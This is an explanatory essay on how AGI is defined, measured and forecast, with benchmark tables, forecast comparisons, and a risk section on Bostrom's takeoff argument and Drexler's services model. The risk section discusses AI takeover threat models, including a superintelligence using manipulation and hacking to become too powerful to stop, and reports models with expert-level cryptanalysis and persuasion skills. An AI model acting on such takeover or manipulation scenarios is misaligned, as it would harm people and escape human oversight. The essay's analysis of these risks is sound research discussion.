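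- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** better than 90% of skilled adults.
- **Virtuoso:** better than 99% of skilled adults.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

Each system is also rated as narrow or general. Deep Blue was a narrow system at the virtuoso level, while ChatGPT in 2023 was a general system at the emerging level. Rating performance and generality separately keeps an excellent chess program from appearing partway to AGI. But a general system gets a single performance level across a wide range of tasks, and a model that is superhuman at mathematics and emerging at counting objects doesn't fit any of the five levels well.

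The company's newer framework addresses this by dropping the single level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

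Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and the same access to tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have finished secondary school.
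3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system beats.

The profile does not combine the faculty scores into a total, so it needs no averaging rule. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many such situations.

Few people would meet the second standard, although it sounds like a description of an average person. On the same assumptions as the earlier example about people, with *g* accounting for half of the variance in each ability, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, it would be about one in 1,000. A rule that allows no weak spots therefore holds machines to a stricter standard than we apply to each other.

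DeepMind's framework also treats tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model relies on a very long prompt in place of lasting memory, or on web search in place of accurate recall. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. A product that saves notes about its users and looks them up later could therefore do well on memory in DeepMind's profile, while the model inside it scored zero under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Customers care about how the whole product performs, but a researcher who wants to know whether models can learn continuously needs to assess the model itself.

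This scoring method is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of imaginary systems, and they say good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Easy questions that catch out the best models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from another Google team, provides some of the best evidence on how uneven current models are. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

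The questions come in sets of four that test the same skill with different details. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on 18 models and calculated two main figures: the chance of getting a question right on a single try, and the chance of getting a whole set right four times over, which requires all 16 answers to be correct. They also calculated the stricter figure for each type of question.

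| Model | One try | All 16 | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

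The five models with the best consistency scores answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but only about 86% correctly on all 16 tries. If their mistakes had been random and spread evenly over all the questions, they would have answered only about 60% correctly on all 16. They did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, some of which they got wrong on every try.

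An AI model that sorted the wrong answers from all 18 models estimated that 73% were errors of visual perception, though only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects, often by just one. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its all-16 score by 42 points on mathematics and symbols but by only 3 on vision.

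AI models are also uneven within vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first or joint first in 14 of them, but Qwen-3.8-Max beat it at perceiving colours. Counting was the hardest ability. The researchers tested eight models before adding GPT-6 Astra, and 62% of the counting items were solved by none of them, compared with 16% of items overall.

These results don't mean that people are better at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each set to four people and kept the set only if at least three of them got it right. Even on the questions they kept, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than any of the six models in the table. They didn't ask the same people to answer 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

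The questions also target AI's weak points, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. The exam therefore probably makes models look less reliable than they would be on random everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the weaknesses have persisted in newer models.

### Whether a human map fits machines

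The main objection to these profiles is that their categories come from human test results. The CHC model groups tests by how people's scores on them correlate. Machines learn differently from people, and their strengths and weaknesses may not fall into the same groups.

Test scores for GPT-5 and other top models suggest that the important boundary in their abilities is between text and everything else, which cuts across several CHC domains. In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks for text, a quarter of the marks for images and none for sound. Its overall score of 4 out of 10 therefore combines tasks it did as well as people with tasks it could hardly do at all. Khoja and Hiscott report a similar split in reasoning. On Raven's matrices, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of the puzzle instead of the picture, and with the descriptions they outscored most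 people.

Kelly and colleagues found that people and models also have trouble with different things. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. Over 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The exact figure doesn't mean much, because people and models did not answer identical sets of questions and the team had chosen all the questions to trip up models. But a test designer would have been wrong to assume that what is hard for people is also hard for models.

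A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the other three in the set, which is an even bigger problem for the profiles. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but almost always solved the rest. We assume that a child who can count the mugs in three photographs can count them in a fourth. Psychological tests rely on that assumption when they use a few questions to measure a broad ability, but it is much less safe for AI.

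A good reply to part of this is that people designed offices, forms, roads and jobs for other people, so a machine that does human work has to meet human demands, however it works internally. Burnell and colleagues take this approach, rating what a system can accomplish, not how it does it. They accept that some aspects of human thinking may not matter for machines, but they expect a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to rule out some tasks that most people can do. They also drew on laboratory experiments and studies of patients with brain damage, which makes it easier to include abilities that nearly all adults share. A model built only from differences between people can miss those abilities.

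The reply justifies using human abilities as a checklist of what to test, but it doesn't show that a machine with a good score can do the work. For people, decades of evidence link test scores to job performance, but no comparable evidence exists for AI profiles. Burnell and colleagues say companies still need to test a system on the actual tasks before they use it. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

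If human work sets the standard, it should also set the weights, and few if any jobs seem to need all ten domains equally. An AI bookkeeper would lose one point from its AGI score for having no sense of rhythm, though this probably wouldn't affect its work, and ten points for forgetting its customers every night, which would make it close to useless.

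## How the definition of AGI changes forecasts

In 2026 some well-known people in AI said that AGI had arrived, while others expected it to take decades. They were looking at much the same models, but disagreed partly about how fast AI was improving and partly about what "AGI" means.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In a commentary for Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made the most careful case that AGI is here. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth plus depth, where depth means being strong in each field, such as mathematics, language or practical reasoning. On this view, a general intelligence can make mistakes and have gaps, and it doesn't have to work like a human mind or surpass one.

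Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, roughly what the Turing test covers. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which almost no one achieves. They think the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is enough to count as general intelligence because we don't require more of people.

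AGI is commonly defined as AI that can do almost everything a human can. Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, asks, "which human?" If the answer is an expert in every field, as in Kurzweil's 2025 definition, no person meets that definition either.

That is a good objection to the strictest standards, but the conclusion still depends on letting strengths make up for gaps. Chen and colleagues could accept Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 57% for GPT-5 and still call the model generally intelligent.

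*Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply, objects that the work it answers slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two can differ a great deal. A ten-year-old has general intelligence in the everyday sense, but a machine with only the same abilities would fail most definitions of AGI. Duraisamy prefers the intermediate label "jagged/operational" general intelligence for models that do many tasks at expert level but still fail at others. He expects AGI without those qualifiers fairly soon.

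When Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI," he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman's question about when AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion, Kahn reported. Huang noted that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. In the same interview, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

AI could pass Fridman's test with one lucky product. If AI agents launched a million apps and only one became a brief craze, AI would meet the standard without showing that it could do anything except make apps. Running an ordinary business may be harder. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese analysis, describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, granted leave too readily and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

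Huang offered no test for his September claim about GPT-6 Astra. It followed a briefing where OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two Australian researchers who rejected the claim. One of them, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities, and confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

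One success is enough to show that AGI exists under Fridman's standard, while one trivial failure is enough to show that it doesn't under Walsh's. Huang and Walsh could therefore agree about everything Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

The other researcher, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, said Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim, and equally to avoid saying that AGI has not been achieved.

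Many definitions also leave out how often a system has to succeed. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%. For an employer who needs 99%, the time would presumably be much shorter.

### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something workers and investors care about, but leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson objected that economic value is a strange way to define intelligence because it depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

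The value of a task can also change because AI can do it. Suppose AI became better than people at translation and the price of a translation fell to almost nothing. At the old wages, AI would have taken over valuable work, but at the new wages translation would have little value, so the same ability would hardly count towards AGI. Anyone who uses OpenAI's definition therefore has to specify which year's wages to use.

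For several years a version of this definition had legal force. OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft covered only "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft stood to lose its rights to later systems once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause's later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to check any declaration of AGI.

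Profit is a poor measure of ability. If two companies had identical systems but one faced a rival that gave its models away, the other might be the only one to earn $100 billion. A narrow system could also reach that threshold, for instance by being extraordinarily good at choosing advertisements. OpenAI was far below it. Kahn reports that the company took in about $13 billion in 2025 and still burned through $8 billion in cash.

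The clause now appears to have ended. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison concluded from the new wording that the clause was gone, and Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

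When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea, according to Huxiu. A few months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft could have lost some of its rights. OpenAI can now announce AGI without contractual consequences, so an announcement is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2025.

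### Why the definitions came apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has explained why people could use the term "AGI" for so long without settling what it meant. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschool child to a high-school student to someone with a PhD, it would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. It wouldn't have mattered much whether AGI meant doing most tasks or all of them, matching human performance or exceeding it, doing valuable work or learning quickly.

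Progress has been very uneven, so AI may meet some definitions of AGI long before others. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When AI was far from the cloud, the term was clear enough to indicate a direction. Today's models are inside it, and they meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'.

An invented example shows how large the gaps can be. Suppose there are ten abilities, and AI reaches human level in them in these years:

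2023, 2024, 2024, 2025, 2025, 2026, 2026, 2027, 2029, 2034

Someone who defines AGI as matching people in five of the ten abilities will date it to 2025. Someone who requires nine will date it to 2029, and someone who requires all ten will date it to 2034, even though all three agree on when each ability reaches human level. If all ten abilities had instead reached human level in 2026 or 2027, the three people's dates would have differed by at most a year.

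In the example, people who were all honest and well informed could easily argue from 2025 to 2034 about whether AGI had arrived, whatever AGI "really" means. Continuing arguments therefore don't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, contrary to Huxiu's claim that the dispute would have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold.

Toner thinks that the term AGI stopped being useful as early as 2022 and that people should name the specific milestone they mean. Examples include AI that can do all AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Some forecasters already do this. One reader of her post blamed the confusion on people who find it useful to claim that they have reached AGI and adjust the definition to fit.

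### How linked abilities change the odds

The last example used certain dates, but real forecasts use probabilities. If each of ten abilities has a 90% chance of reaching human level by 2030, the chance that all ten do so depends on how closely they are linked. If they are independent, the chance is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If they are so closely linked that either all ten reach human level by then or none does, it is 90%.

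The middle column below shows a case in between, where the abilities correlate at 0.5. It is based on bell curves, like the earlier examples about people.

| Standard for AGI by 2030 | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 | Rise as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of the ten | Over 99.9% | 96% | 90% |
| At least nine | 74% | 77% | 90% |
| All ten | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The strength of a general factor therefore affects the forecast. If the abilities rise exactly together, all three definitions give the same answer, as in Toner's world of even progress. If the abilities are independent, a forecaster can be almost certain of AGI or think it unlikely, depending only on the definition. A strong link makes AGI much more likely under the strict definition but slightly less likely under the loose one, because a single setback can delay all the abilities.

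Researchers have not measured the correlations in this table. Benchmark studies compare models with each other, but a forecaster needs to know whether the abilities that AI still lacks will arrive together. One ability can stand still while most of the others improve, as memory storage did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But arrival dates could be closely linked even if the abilities had nothing in common, because a shortage of chips or a collapse in investment would delay work on all of them.

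Even if a general factor explains 75% of the variance in test scores, using 0.75 in this calculation would therefore be a mistake. The factor is a reason to think the independent column is too pessimistic about the strict standard, but it doesn't give a number to use instead.

### What forecasters were asked

#### The 2023 survey

A survey from October 2023 shows how much the wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the predictions of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047.

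Another group estimated a 50% chance that by 2116 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The forecasts for tasks and for occupations are 69 years apart, and surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than 60 years. Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts differ so much. Respondents to the occupation questions first had to think about specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and then about a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Only the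 task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Forecasts also depended on how people were asked to answer. Respondents who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it about 17 years away. For those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the 50% date was 34 years away. Survey results can therefore differ even when respondents share the same definition of AGI and the same view of progress.

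#### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives one of the most exact definitions of AGI: a commercial system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by how people performed in 2025. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

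In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) answered 2047. Both dates assume that this agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of such agreement by 2050 is about 40%, and the 50% date falls in the late 2050s.

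A footnote to the same post defines the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is harder in that it compares AI with the best people instead of the top tenth, but easier in that a system could fail at a few whole occupations and still pass. Definitions in casual forecasts are likely to be much less consistent, since even a careful survey ended up with two versions.

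The forecasting site Metaculus has a weak and a strong version of its AGI question. The weak one combines a text-based Turing test with common-sense puzzles, school mathematics and an old Atari game. The strong one includes an adversarial Turing test, in which judges ask hard questions to expose the machine, and a robotics task. For the robotics task, according to a copy of the criteria on the Longterm Wiki, the AI must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable hardware.

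Someone who expected AI to write brilliant novels in 2028 but to struggle with small screws until 2035 would give very different answers to the two Metaculus questions. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work, so the model car would make no difference there. The strong question is also lenient in one way, because it requires only one successful demonstration of the assembly.

Forecasts from November 2026 give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, avoids the term AGI and uses narrower milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as one good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They think such AI will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance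 that AI "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

The first milestone by itself is narrow excellence, since a system could be superb at AI research and hopeless at law. It matters because such a system could help build better ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030.

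The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (rapid progress as AI improves AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, forecasts "transformative AI" instead, meaning systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. In July 2026 his median was 2038, but his 80% range ran from about three years away to more than a century away, and he thinks the best short answer is that we don't know.

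| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
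| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world, and science moves twice as fast | Median 2038 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
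| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI beats any human expert after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### Separating definition from pace

When one person gives different dates for different milestones, the gap comes from how the milestones are defined. Disagreement between people answering the same question is about the pace of progress or what might interrupt it.

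Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who put the chance of the same intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. They disagreed about pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about pace. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he uses their definition of a superhuman AI researcher but thinks one is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

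Forecasts also change when the milestone stays the same, because people change their minds about the pace of progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the forecast for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. That is a big change for one year, but it is small compared with the 69 years between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation".

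Comparing the Forecasting Research Institute with the AI Futures Project is harder, because both the people and the questions differ. The institute's experts say 2050, while Lifland and colleagues see a roughly even chance before 2028. The AI Futures Project has the earlier forecast even though its milestone is harder in the most important respect, since it compares AI with top experts and the institute compares it with the 90th percentile. The institute's requirements on cost and panel agreement might add a few years, but hardly twenty, so most of the gap must come from different expectations about the pace of AI progress.

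Some of it may also reflect when the forecasters answered. The institute's survey closed in May. Lifland and colleagues wrote after METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was very unlikely by November even in their most aggressive model. Their forecast moved far because of this single report and could move back, since the estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.2.

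Ord raises another problem with defining AGI by jobs. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. It might have more potential than any person alive but still lack the experience and relationships that a senior lawyer or chief executive needs. He estimates that acquiring them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Two forecasters who agree about how fast the technology is improving could therefore give dates for AGI 20 years apart if one defines it by ability and the other by work.

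The two kinds of disagreement also affect each other. If progress in the ten-ability example doubles in speed at the end of 2026, the last ability reaches human level in 2030 instead of 2034, and the gap between "half" and "all" shrinks from nine years to five. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. If so, people may not have long to argue about which milestone counts as AGI. If progress is slower, as in Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation, they could be arguing about it for another decade or more.

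## How the definition changes risk assessments

People often treat the arrival of AGI as the point where AI becomes dangerous, so those who define AGI differently also disagree about when to worry. Whether AGI is a good marker of danger depends on how AI's abilities are linked. If one factor drives them all, a system that becomes good at improving AI should soon be good at everything else, and a single measurement could show how close AI is to that point. If the abilities are separate, a system could be dangerous long before it met any strict definition of AGI.

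### Bostrom's takeoff argument

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asks how quickly AI might go from human level to superintelligence, which in his sense means far beyond people in virtually every domain. He calls this transition the takeoff and describes its speed with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If recalcitrance doubles, the same effort produces half as much improvement.

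At first, nearly all the effort comes from human researchers. As the system gets better at AI research, it does more of the work. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the system contributes more than people do. After that, each improvement helps produce the next. If optimisation power is c times the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant at R, intelligence grows exponentially at a rate of c/R. With c and R equal to 1 and time in years, it doubles about every 8.3 months.

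Recalcitrance might not stay constant. It could rise in proportion to intelligence if researchers make the easy improvements first. The extra effort would then only offset the extra difficulty, so intelligence would rise by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance fell as the system improved, growth would be faster than exponential. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff more likely than a slow one.

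Bostrom also lists six "superpowers" a superintelligence might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A system with only the first could use it to acquire the other five. With all six, it might become too powerful for any government or company to stop. So his warning depends on a link between skill at AI research and skill at everything else.

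### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Critics object that Bostrom changes what he means by "intelligence" during his argument. Sometimes he means the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, sometimes a quantity that one number can measure, and sometimes skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous seems to need intelligence to mean breadth of ability, a single quantity, and skill at planning. Breadth implies that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI, because building AI is one of the mental tasks people do. Exponential growth needs a single quantity because the equation has only one variable, and a system with hundreds of unrelated skills might have no single thing to increase. Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, even making as many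 paperclips as possible, relies on intelligence as planning skill. Critics find this claim easier to believe of a pure planner than of a machine that can also reflect on ethics and the meaning of life, but a pure planner might be bad at hacking or persuading people.

The part of this objection about goals is fairly weak. Many people who knew literature and moral philosophy deeply have wanted terrible things, so being able to reflect on a goal doesn't guarantee that anyone will give it up.

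The part about growth is harder to answer. Bostrom's defenders reply that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the human mind may account for most of our reasoning. Critics answer that the human mind and the history of AI both suggest that intelligence has many special-purpose parts. The evidence on *g* doesn't settle this, because one cause or many could produce the same correlations. But the equation also works for several abilities, so we can check how much the number of abilities matters.

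### Growth with several abilities

Suppose a system has k abilities that each need their own share of the effort, and all start at the same level with the same constant recalcitrance, R. If the system divides its effort equally, each ability gets 1/k of it and grows at a rate of c/(kR). Growth is still exponential, but k times slower. With ten abilities, the doubling time rises from 8.3 months to 6.9 years.

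Transfer would make up some of the difference. In the earlier example of a developer training a model in 20 subjects, a tenth of each gain carried over to every other subject. If the same were true of these ten abilities, they would double every 3.6 years.

The last row of the table covers a different problem. It assumes that AI research needs all ten abilities and can only be as good as the weakest of them.

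| Assumption | Result when c and R start at 1 |
|---|---|
| One ability | Doubles every 8.3 months |
| Ten abilities, no transfer | Each doubles every 6.9 years |
| Ten abilities, a tenth of each gain carries over | Each doubles every 3.6 years |
| One ability, recalcitrance rises in proportion to it | Gains one starting level a year |
| Ten abilities, one of which cannot improve | The other nine each gain a ninth of a starting level a year |

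If one essential ability cannot improve, optimisation power stays where it started, however good the other nine become, and growth is slow and steady instead of exponential. A milder bottleneck would also matter a great deal. If a tenth of research time goes on something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, making everything else 100 times faster makes research as a whole only about nine times faster, and no further progress elsewhere could make it more than ten times faster.

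Separate abilities would therefore slow a takeoff, as the critics say, but would not prevent one. Even the slowdown depends on how R was estimated. An estimate based on the effort needed to improve a whole system already includes the work on all ten abilities, so dividing it by ten would count that work twice.

The better objection to a fast takeoff is that a missing ability could be a bottleneck, though this applies only if AI research needs that ability. A model with no sense of rhythm, for example, would fail some definitions of AGI, but that lack would hardly slow its work on better models.

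### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to Bostrom's picture in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Bostrom's institute. Drexler expected people to get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each doing a limited job and then stopping. One might search the scientific literature, another design molecules, and a third plan clinical trials, with people deciding what to do with the results.

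The collection of services could eventually do anything a superintelligence could, because some of the services would develop new ones. AI would still speed up AI research, perhaps enormously, but the improvement would happen across an industry. No single system would need all the abilities or have to pursue long-term goals of its own. Drexler accepted that somebody could build a unified superintelligent agent, but he didn't think anybody needed to.

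If he is right, an assessor who waits for one machine to match people at everything is watching for the wrong event. The main dangers would come from what people do with powerful services and from accidents when people connect those services.

One objection is that generality turned out to be useful. Since 2019 the leading companies have put most of their effort into large models that can program, translate, design proteins and control robots. A single model can apply information about chemistry to a programming problem, whereas separate services have to pass results to one another. Another objection is that companies have a strong commercial reason to build agents, because a customer who wants a project finished would usually rather hand it to one agent than assemble and supervise twenty services.

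Drexler's supporters can reply that a model may know about every subject and still do one bounded task at a time, without pursuing anything afterwards. People already use AI this way much of the time. His point that broad ability doesn't require a single agent with lasting goals has held up well, although his picture of many specialised systems has not. How reassuring this is depends on how long companies let their agents run and how closely anyone checks them.

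### Whether skill at AI research would bring the rest

Bostrom and Drexler agree that AI skilled at AI research could lead to AI skilled at many other things. If so, the risk from a superhuman AI researcher with few other skills would depend on how soon it could build a system with the skills it lacked.

Developers already have a general method for adding skills to an AI. They create practice tasks with a way to score the answers, then train the AI on them with reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. Building one mostly takes programming and judgement, so an AI that excelled at AI research should be able to build many more. It wouldn't have to be good at law to build one for legal work, just as Deep Blue's engineers didn't have to be able to beat Kasparov themselves.

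In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that further training on tasks could already turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more intelligent systems.

This should work best where a computer can easily check the answer. In Anthropic's recent work on cryptography, its model needed about a week to find a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of a standard cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. They were not cryptographers, so experts might have been quicker. Cipher problems at least have a right answer, whereas testing a new way of teaching children to read means teaching children for a year or more.

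A system that excels at AI research would therefore probably gain other abilities at very different speeds. Programming and mathematics would come quickly, and work that depends on slow experiments or on people's trust would come later. Such a takeoff could produce very dangerous skills in a system that meets neither Kurzweil's definition of AGI nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling how far this process has gone. METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it estimated the company's rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

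### Dangerous skills without AGI

Even without a takeoff, an AI with one excellent skill may be able to do serious harm. Two cases from 2026 show how far particular skills have come.

#### The HAWK signature scheme

A digital signature scheme lets a browser check that a website belongs to whoever claims to run it. The US standards agency NIST was considering a new scheme, HAWK, because it was meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

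In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography behind HAWK, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

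Nobody's data was at risk, because HAWK was not in use, and its larger keys remained impractical to break even with the new attack. Anthropic told the designers in June, before publishing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental system, and the review is meant to find flaws at this stage. But the same skill could do enormous damage if applied to a scheme that banks and governments already rely on, and Anthropic asks how researchers should respond if a model finds such a weakness.

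Claude Mythos Preview did not need to be AGI under any strict definition to do this. But it reviewed the literature, did the mathematics, and wrote and ran its own code, so it was not narrow in the way a chess program is. The case shows that a broad model with gaps can have a dangerous skill at or near the level of top experts. It is much weaker evidence that a system with only that skill could have done the same. A person also filled some of the model's gaps, as anyone trying to misuse such a model probably would.

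#### Persuasion

The other case concerns persuasion, a skill that almost everybody has to some degree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. Each persuader tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question, and that person rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

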